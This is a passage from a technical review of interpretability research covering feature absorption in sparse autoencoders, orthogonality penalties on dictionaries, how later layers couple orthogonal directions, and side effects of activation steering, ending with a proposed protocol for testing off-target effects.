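OrtSAE explains 0.7 percentage points less variance than BatchTopK in both models. Matryoshka explains 3.2 and 4.7 points less, but it almost eliminates absorption and is better at removing spurious correlations. Its decoder vectors overlap slightly more than OrtSAE's, so low overlap is not the only way to avoid absorption.

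OrtSAE may leave some absorption because small overlaps are enough to cause it. For an overlap of 0.12, like the one between the "short" entry and the probe, the squared cosine is only about 0.014. Jin and colleagues make the related objection that the penalty acts on decoder vectors, whereas absorption concerns which entries are active. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, shows that an entry's decoder vector can closely match a feature that never activates the entry. In a small artificial test, this was true of 2 of the 22 features that a well-trained autoencoder had matched with a cosine of at least 0.9, and of 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one.

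Jin and colleagues' alternative, C2R, penalises the strengths of similar entries across a batch. For each entry and its nearest neighbour, it adds two lengths,

√(Σ fᵢ²) + √(Σ fⱼ²)

where the sums run over the activations in the batch, and multiplies the result by the square of their cosine. Take 100 activations from the absorption example, of which 20 equal p and 5 equal p + c. The two lengths add up to 7.24 for the dictionary p and c, and to 7.63 with absorption. This measure therefore favours the correct dictionary, unlike the sum of strengths, and the weighting by cosine removes the penalty from the correct dictionary altogether. The proof that C2R discourages absorption needs a condition on how strong the general feature is, which held for 88.1% of the 4,555 cases of absorption they checked.

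### Retraining a model around an orthogonal dictionary

OrtSAE leaves the language model unchanged. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) train a dictionary and also adapt the language model to it, because they want to change one feature without affecting the others. They begin with a bound on how much changing one feature affects the rest. Let the activation be h = Ds, where s holds the strengths of m features and the columns vᵢ of D have length 1. If each feature i is read by taking the dot product of h with vᵢ, the readings are Dᵀh = Gs, where G = DᵀD. Raising the strength of feature j by δ then changes the reading of feature i by δ(vᵢ · vⱼ).

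They compare the model's output probabilities with those of an ideal model that reads s without interference. If a matrix A turns readings into scores for the possible outputs, the expected squared difference after an intervention, averaged over the choice of feature, is at most

½‖A‖² ( E‖(G − I)s‖² + δ²(m − 1)μ )

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector, and μ is the mean of (vᵢ · vⱼ)² over all pairs of different features. The first term is the interference already present before the intervention, and the second is what the intervention adds. If K randomly chosen features are active, with independent strengths of mean zero and variance σ², both terms depend on the overlap in the same way, and the bound becomes

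½‖A‖² (m − 1) μ (Kσ² + δ²)

This bound is large even for the best dictionary. For 65,536 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, (m − 1)μ is about 28.4, and the Welch bound rules out anything much lower. A penalty can therefore remove the excess overlap that training creates, but little more. The bound on off-target effects also overstates them, because it counts tiny changes in thousands of inactive features, which a TopK step would mostly discard. Since it is only an upper limit, lowering it does not guarantee smaller off-target effects.

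Miller and colleagues first fine-tune an existing TopK autoencoder with 65,536 entries, of which at most 20 are active at once, on a collection of mathematical problems. They add a penalty on the squared dot products of all pairs of decoder vectors, computed at each step for a random sample of 1,024 entries, with a weight of 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴. They then freeze the decoder, insert the autoencoder after layer 13 of the language model's 26 layers so that all information passes through it, and fine-tune the model's attention weights with small, low-rank changes.

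The decoder vectors overlapped most without a penalty, and the overlap fell steadily as the penalty grew. Miller and colleagues conclude that features do not tend toward orthogonality unless training enforces it. But they measured the decoder vectors of an autoencoder, whose sparsity objective itself rewards overlap, so their result does not contradict the evidence that some concepts have nearly orthogonal directions in the model's own activations.

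The penalty did not noticeably affect accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level math word problems. All four versions scored just below the 66.5–77.7% range reported for models with 7 billion parameters trained on the same data.

To test interventions, the researchers found 12 entries for male first names and put each name into 30 word problems. Whenever the entry for the original name was active, they switched it off and added the entry for one of the other 11 names. This gave 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in the solution 62.2% of the time without a penalty and 74.9% with the strictest penalty. The original name almost always disappeared, and the share of correct answers did not differ significantly between the versions.

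These figures mainly show that the intended change succeeded more often. To measure unintended changes, Miller and colleagues compared the solutions before and after the swap, checking how much of the original wording survived in the same order and how far the distribution of active dictionary entries shifted.

| Penalty | Original wording preserved | Shift in active entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
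| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strictest penalty slightly reduced the side effects, but the two weaker ones increased them despite lowering the overlap. So the relation between overlap and side effects is less simple than the bound might suggest. Correct answers are also a weak test of isolation because, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, a person's name doesn't affect the arithmetic.

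Results were similar for other concepts. In swaps involving animals, the strictest penalty raised the share of correct answers from 62.8% to 72.5%, while the new animal appeared about as often as before. In Llama 3.2 1B, stricter penalties again made the new name appear more often. The layers after layer 13 also affect whether a change to one entry stays separate from others, and an angle at layer 13 does not measure their effect.

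### A discovered or an imposed geometry

Both dictionaries in the absorption example reconstruct perfectly, so reconstruction alone cannot show whether an orthogonal dictionary contains the model's own features. A theoretical reason to prefer the orthogonal dictionary for nested features is that it matches the separation into "animal" and "mammal minus animal" that Park and colleagues recommend. The absorbing entry (p + c)/√2 corresponds to "mammal", and c corresponds to "mammal minus animal".

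The penalty can distort features that overlap for other reasons. Suppose a network writes two features along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and they never occur together. An orthogonal dictionary with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs both, but it needs two entries for the second feature. The entry for the first feature is then active at 0.6 even though that feature is absent. When the number of active entries is limited, the extra activation leaves fewer entries for other features and worsens the reconstruction. OrtSAE's small reconstruction loss suggests that such cases are rare or that the penalty is too weak to affect most of them.

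Good benchmark scores are not decisive either. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. An autoencoder of this kind would be a useful control for OrtSAE, because OrtSAE's decoder vectors overlap almost as little as random vectors do.

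Miller and colleagues deliberately impose a geometry. They retrain the language model with the dictionary in place, so the new model has to use the dictionary's entries as directions. This is a reasonable way to build a model that is easier to edit, but it doesn't reveal which directions the original Gemma 2 2B used. They argue that the penalty changes the angles between features without changing the concepts, because the entry for each name has the same position in the dictionary at every penalty strength. But all four dictionaries started from the same trained autoencoder, so we should expect the positions to match. Training with the strictest penalty also left fewer entries in use, only about two thirds as many as training without a penalty.

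## Independence under intervention

A change to one concept passes through every later layer before it reaches the output, and those layers can combine concepts that were separate. Two directions can therefore be exactly orthogonal in the layer where a researcher intervenes and still affect each other in later ones.

### How a later layer couples orthogonal directions

Suppose an activation is (2, 1), with concept A along the first axis and concept B along the second. The next layer adds ReLU(x₁ − 1) to the second coordinate. With and without ablation of A, the result is

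unchanged: (2, 1) → (2, 1 + 1) = (2, 2)

A ablated: (0, 1) → (0, 1 + 0) = (0, 1)

Because A and B are orthogonal, ablating A does not change B at the same layer. At the next layer, however, B has a strength of 1 instead of 2. Ablating B does not change A at either layer: the strengths of A and B are (2, 0) at the first and (2, 1) at the next. Cosine similarity cannot show this difference because it is the same for A with B as for B with A.

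For a small change along v, the reading along w at a later layer changes by about w · Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the later activation with respect to the earlier one. In the example, as long as x₁ is above 1,

J = [[1, 0], [1, 1]]

Independence therefore requires w · Jv = 0, not just w · v = 0. Since each layer adds its output to the residual stream, J is the identity matrix plus the effect of the layers in between, and orthogonality makes only the identity's contribution zero. The bound on off-target effects from dictionary overlap also omits coupling through these layers, because the ideal model used for comparison has the same later processing.

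Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter criterion in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, where two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. They find that orthogonal directions in language models can fail this test.

Strength here is the cosine similarity between a concept's direction and the activation. Ablation shortens the activation, which slightly increases the magnitude of its cosine with any direction orthogonal to the ablated one. If the ablated direction had a cosine of 0.2 with the activation, the increase is about 2%. A dot product avoids this problem because it doesn't divide by the activation's length.

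Directions can also pass the ablation test and still interact under steering. At (0.5, 1) instead of (2, 1), the ReLU is off, so ablating either A or B does not affect the other. But adding 2 to the first coordinate switches the ReLU on and raises B from 1 to 2.5. A result on independence therefore holds only for the type of intervention, range of strengths and set of inputs tested. Within those limits, orthogonal directions can stay separate, as clock times and weekdays did in Llama.

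### Antonyms and human ratings

Other couplings come from overlap between the directions themselves. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) compare such overlaps with the way people associate meanings. Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate words on scales such as soft–hard and kind–cruel. The ratings are strongly correlated across scales, and three underlying dimensions capture much of their variation: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (moving or still).

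Kozlowski and colleagues used 301 words and 28 scales from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. For each scale, they took ten pairs of antonyms, normalized the difference between the two word vectors in each pair to length one, and averaged the ten differences to get a direction. The vectors came from the embedding matrix, which supplies a token's vector before any layer has processed it. They used a word's cosine similarity with the direction as the model's rating of the word on that scale.

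In three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, these ratings had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 with the human ones, depending on the scale. The relations between scales matched more closely. Kozlowski and colleagues computed the correlation between every pair of scales in both the survey and the 12-billion-parameter model, and the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.82. Many pairs of scale directions were nearly orthogonal, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, and the cosines had a correlation of 0.76 with the survey's correlations. Overlaps between languages also followed linguistic similarity.

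Three principal components explained 40–55% of the variance in the models' ratings. If the 28 scales were uncorrelated, three components would explain about 11%, or perhaps 18% allowing for chance correlations in a sample of 301 words. The first component clearly corresponded to evaluation, and the third roughly to activity. The second was closer to vibrancy than to potency, with "plain" at one end and "spicy" at the other. Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

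To test whether the overlaps matter, Kozlowski and colleagues moved a word's vector along one scale and asked the model about another. For example, they moved "winter" towards "beautiful" by 35% of the vector's length, restored the original length, and asked whether the model associates the word more with "kind" or "cruel". They compared the probabilities of the two answers, averaging over ten antonym pairs and both orders of presentation. The model rated "winter" as kinder as well as more beautiful. Across all pairs of scales, the effect on the second scale grew in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. In the smallest model, it averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales.

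Part of this result follows from the geometry. If two scales have a cosine of 0.3, shifting a word's embedding by 0.35 along one moves it by about 0.1 along the other, even before the first layer. The experiment also shows that the later layers preserve this relation well enough for it to appear in the model's answers. The result is a trend across hundreds of pairs, so some orthogonal pairs may still interact.

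### An error or knowledge of meanings

Kozlowski and colleagues argue that the overlap accurately reflects meaning and is not an accident of superposition. People who call something soft also tend to call it kind, and a model needs this association to understand them. When the researchers whitened the embeddings, which removes much of the overlap, agreement with human ratings fell by about 20%. This fits their argument but does not settle it, because whitening also amplifies the directions in which word vectors vary least, and any noise there would lower the agreement too.

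A model can match people's ratings and still be wrong, because some of the associations in those ratings are prejudices, such as the tendency to think attractive people are kinder than others.

Whether an off-target effect is an error depends on what the intervention represents. If the shift towards "beautiful" represents evidence, such as someone describing the thing as beautiful, then raising the estimate of kindness is a sound inference, given that beauty and kindness go together. If a researcher wants to change only the thing's beauty, the same effect is a mistake, since repainting a house does not make its owner kinder. Adding a vector is the same operation in both cases, so the operation alone does not determine whether the effect is an error.

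One could distinguish a reasonable default from a fault by checking whether other information overrides the association. Beauty and kindness are causally separable, since a story can have a beautiful and cruel queen. A model that expects kindness when the text mentions only her beauty has learned a reasonable default. If steering the model towards beauty also makes it describe her as kinder after three pages about her cruelty, the coupling is a fault. The prompts in this study contained only the word and the two antonyms, so the study measured defaults.

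### Personality traits with orthogonal directions

Making the directions orthogonal removes their overlap, so any coupling that remains must have another source. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested this with the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B up and down on one trait at a time, and GPT-4o-mini rated the results on all five traits from 1 to 5. They then repeated the experiment with an exactly orthogonal set of directions. The table averages their figures over the five steered traits, ignoring the sign of the off-target change.

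| Model | Directions | Change in steered trait | Largest change in another trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Orthogonal | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Ministral-8B | Original | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Ministral-8B | Orthogonal | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Orthogonal directions reduced the largest off-target effect by only 7% in one model and 15% in the other. The remaining effects are very large, since the biggest possible change on this scale is 4 points. Steering Llama towards openness, for instance, raised openness by 2.9 points but still lowered neuroticism by 3.0. Fluency also seems to have suffered, although Bhandari and colleagues took the figures for the original directions from an earlier paper.

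These results do not show where the remaining coupling arises. It could come from later layers or from the rating model, which may score any cheerful text as both extraverted and agreeable. The experiment has no random directions for comparison, and the largest of four changes overstates the typical change.

### Angles as a forecast of side effects

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) covered far more behaviours and did include random directions. The researchers built difference-of-means directions for 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, empathy and taking the initiative, in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. About 50 directions per model reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. The researchers steered with each of these, and another language model scored the output on all 67 behaviours.

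Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect. The median of these effects was 0.20–0.25 points on a four-point scale, whereas random directions changed scores by about 0.007. A single contrast between elaborate and terse answers accounted for roughly 64% of the variation in the effects, so many separately named behaviours rise and fall together. A language model assigned the scores, and a human rater's ordering agreed closely with them for only 4 of the 15 behaviours checked.

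Many effects were asymmetric, as in the ReLU example. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty reduced thoroughness. No symmetric measure can predict both effects. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation for behaviours held out of the fit, and the best variant, which used whitening, reached 23%.

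This relation is much weaker than the one Kozlowski and colleagues found, probably because their task was simpler. Their models judged a single word using the same kind of antonyms that defined the direction. Ong and colleagues measured behaviours in whole generated texts, which take many more steps of computation.

To predict side effects better, Ong and colleagues estimated what the later layers do. From ordinary text, they fitted a linear map W from activations at the steering layer to activations four or five layers later. They then predicted the effect of steering direction vᵢ on behaviour j as

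rⱼ · Wvᵢ

where rⱼ is a linear probe for behaviour j at the later layer. This has the same form as w · Jv. For the effects it predicted to be largest, the method gave the right sign in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. It ranked side effects better than plain cosine similarity did, but only moderately well, with rank correlations of 0.27–0.39. One reason may be that W comes from text in which features are correlated, so it partly records what goes together and not what causes what.

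### Steering several traits at once

Interference matters most when someone wants to control two related traits together, such as making a patient-support chatbot warm but not sycophantic. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) attributes the interference between summed vectors to one shift distorting the activations that the next one acts on.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer et al., 2026) makes two changes to the usual procedure. The first is to set a trait's reading to a chosen value instead of adding a fixed amount. On its own, this change makes the result depend on the order in which traits are set. Suppose the directions u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8) overlap, and the goal is to move both readings from 0 to 1, starting at (0, 0). Setting the first reading to 1 gives (1, 0), whose reading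 along u₂ is 0.6. Adding 0.4u₂ then brings the second reading to 1, but it moves the point to (1.24, 0.32) and so raises the first reading to 1.24.

Their second change is to write the relevant part of the activation as z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ and set z₁ and z₂ separately. They call this orthogonalisation, but the angle between the vectors that the method adds stays the same. The method changes only how it reads z₁ and z₂, using for each trait a direction perpendicular to the other trait's writing direction.

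They tested the method on Llama 2 7B Chat with multiple-choice questions about traits such as seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems. The directions for these two traits have a cosine of 0.87. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of one trait's score as the strength of the other varies. The first row averages ten combinations of related traits.

| Traits | Adding vectors | Setting readings, measured trait first | Setting readings, measured trait second | Setting z₁ and z₂ |
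|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related (mean cosine 0.76) | 1.51 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Wealth-seeking, while varying myopia (cosine 0.03) | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from setting readings instead of adding vectors. Sensitivity fell by more than half even for wealth-seeking and myopia, whose directions were already nearly orthogonal and for which the new coordinates make almost no difference. For related traits, the new coordinates made the result independent of the order, but left more interference than the better-placed trait had without them.

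Warmth and sycophancy remained hard to steer separately. Steering against sycophancy alone reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 85% to 46%, but also reduced the share of warm ones from 61.5% to 26.5%. Steering towards warmth at the same time raised the warm share to 30% with ordinary addition and to 43% with the new method, while 51.5% of answers were sycophantic in both cases. Ogasawara and colleagues point out that their training texts included hardly any that were warm without being sycophantic. The steering directions may therefore mix the two concepts, as any difference of means does when concepts occur together.

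Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 traits and compared each trait's score, from 0 to 100, with its score when steered alone. They call a pair constructive if both traits score at least 50 and neither loses more than 20 points, dominant if one trait stays at 50 or above while the other loses more than 20, and destructive if both lose more than 20. Destructive pairs occurred only among traits that the model does not show by default.

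This is partly expected, because a default trait starts with a high score and hardly depends on its vector. Zeng and colleagues also gave both vectors the highest strength they had used for single traits. If the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, their sum is 1.41 times as long as either, so some pairs may have collapsed only because the combined steering was too strong. Steering with one trait vector plus a random vector of the same length would test this.

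### A protocol for testing off-target effects

Researchers should monitor concepts whose directions are similar to the target's, concepts that often accompany the target in text, and a fixed panel of concepts that seem unrelated to it. Ong and colleagues found that which behaviour they measured explained 34–49% of the variation in the size of side effects, while which behaviour they steered explained only 5–15%. Some behaviours evidently shift under almost any intervention. The prompts must give each behaviour a chance to appear, since a change in how a model answers dangerous questions cannot show up in its responses to recipe requests. Each pair should be tested both ways, because steering one concept can affect a second more than steering the second affects the first.

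An experiment should measure the concepts at the layer of the intervention, at several later layers and in the output. At the layer of the intervention, the reading along a direction orthogonal to the edited one must stay exactly the same, which is a useful check on the code. Later layers need their own probes, trained on data in which the concepts vary independently. Ablation should cover every layer, because a later layer can write the removed component back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removes one direction at all 80 layers of a model for this reason.

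The choice of random baseline can determine the result. An isotropic direction, which is equally likely to point anywhere, is a weak baseline. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), ablating a concept's direction removed 66.3% of the separation between classes on average, while ablating a random direction removed only the 1/d expected by chance in d dimensions. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, suggest using the difference between two real activations from unrelated text as a baseline instead. This difference mixes features that the model uses, and it changed GPT-2's predictions more than an isotropic direction of equal length.

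However, directions of equal length can affect a model by different amounts, because it may be far more sensitive to one than to another. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore scales every direction until it changes the next-token probabilities on neutral prompts by the same Kullback–Leibler divergence, about 0.1. At this scale, a direction against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B had an average effect of 4.23 on the difference in log-odds between answers. The paper compares this direction with 320 directions of each of three kinds. One kind, the sign-randomised directions, comes from the same pairs of examples, but the member of each pair that counts as positive is chosen at random.

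| Random directions | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction | Effect at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.01 | 2.35 |
| Within the eight main components of the activations | 0.34 | 3.84 |
| Sign-randomised | 0.58 | 4.12 |

The sign-randomised directions were the strictest baseline, but many of them closely resemble the real direction. The four that exceeded its effect all had cosines above 0.80 with it. Luo and colleagues measured the intended effect, but the same comparison works for unintended ones. Differences between real activations, scaled to an equal divergence, make a sensible main baseline. Anyone who also uses sign-randomised directions should report their cosines with the real direction.

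*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports steering strength relative to the typical length of activations at the layer, which allows comparison across layers and models. The upper limit on strength is the point where the text breaks down. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses the highest strength that keeps its incoherence score at or below 10%. Ong and colleagues use five strengths within the range where the text stays coherent and fit a line through the scores, which is better than relying on a single strength.

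The range of steering strengths tested should include negative values. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), weak steering sometimes improved unrelated measures, and reversing the direction removed or reversed the gain. This suggests a link between the concepts, since general disruption would not depend on the sign. Side effects in that paper also tended to grow with the intended effect, so a comparison of two methods should hold the intended effect equal, or the weaker method will appear to have smaller side effects.

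*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) summarises interference as the average absolute change across all non-target attributes. Using absolute values stops increases and decreases from cancelling, but noise then raises the average, so the figure means little without the same average for the random directions.

Finding no significant effect does not establish independence. The experiments of Ong and colleagues, for example, could detect only effects of about 0.10 points or more. To claim independence, researchers need to set a tolerance beforehand and show that the confidence interval for the off-target effect lies entirely within it.
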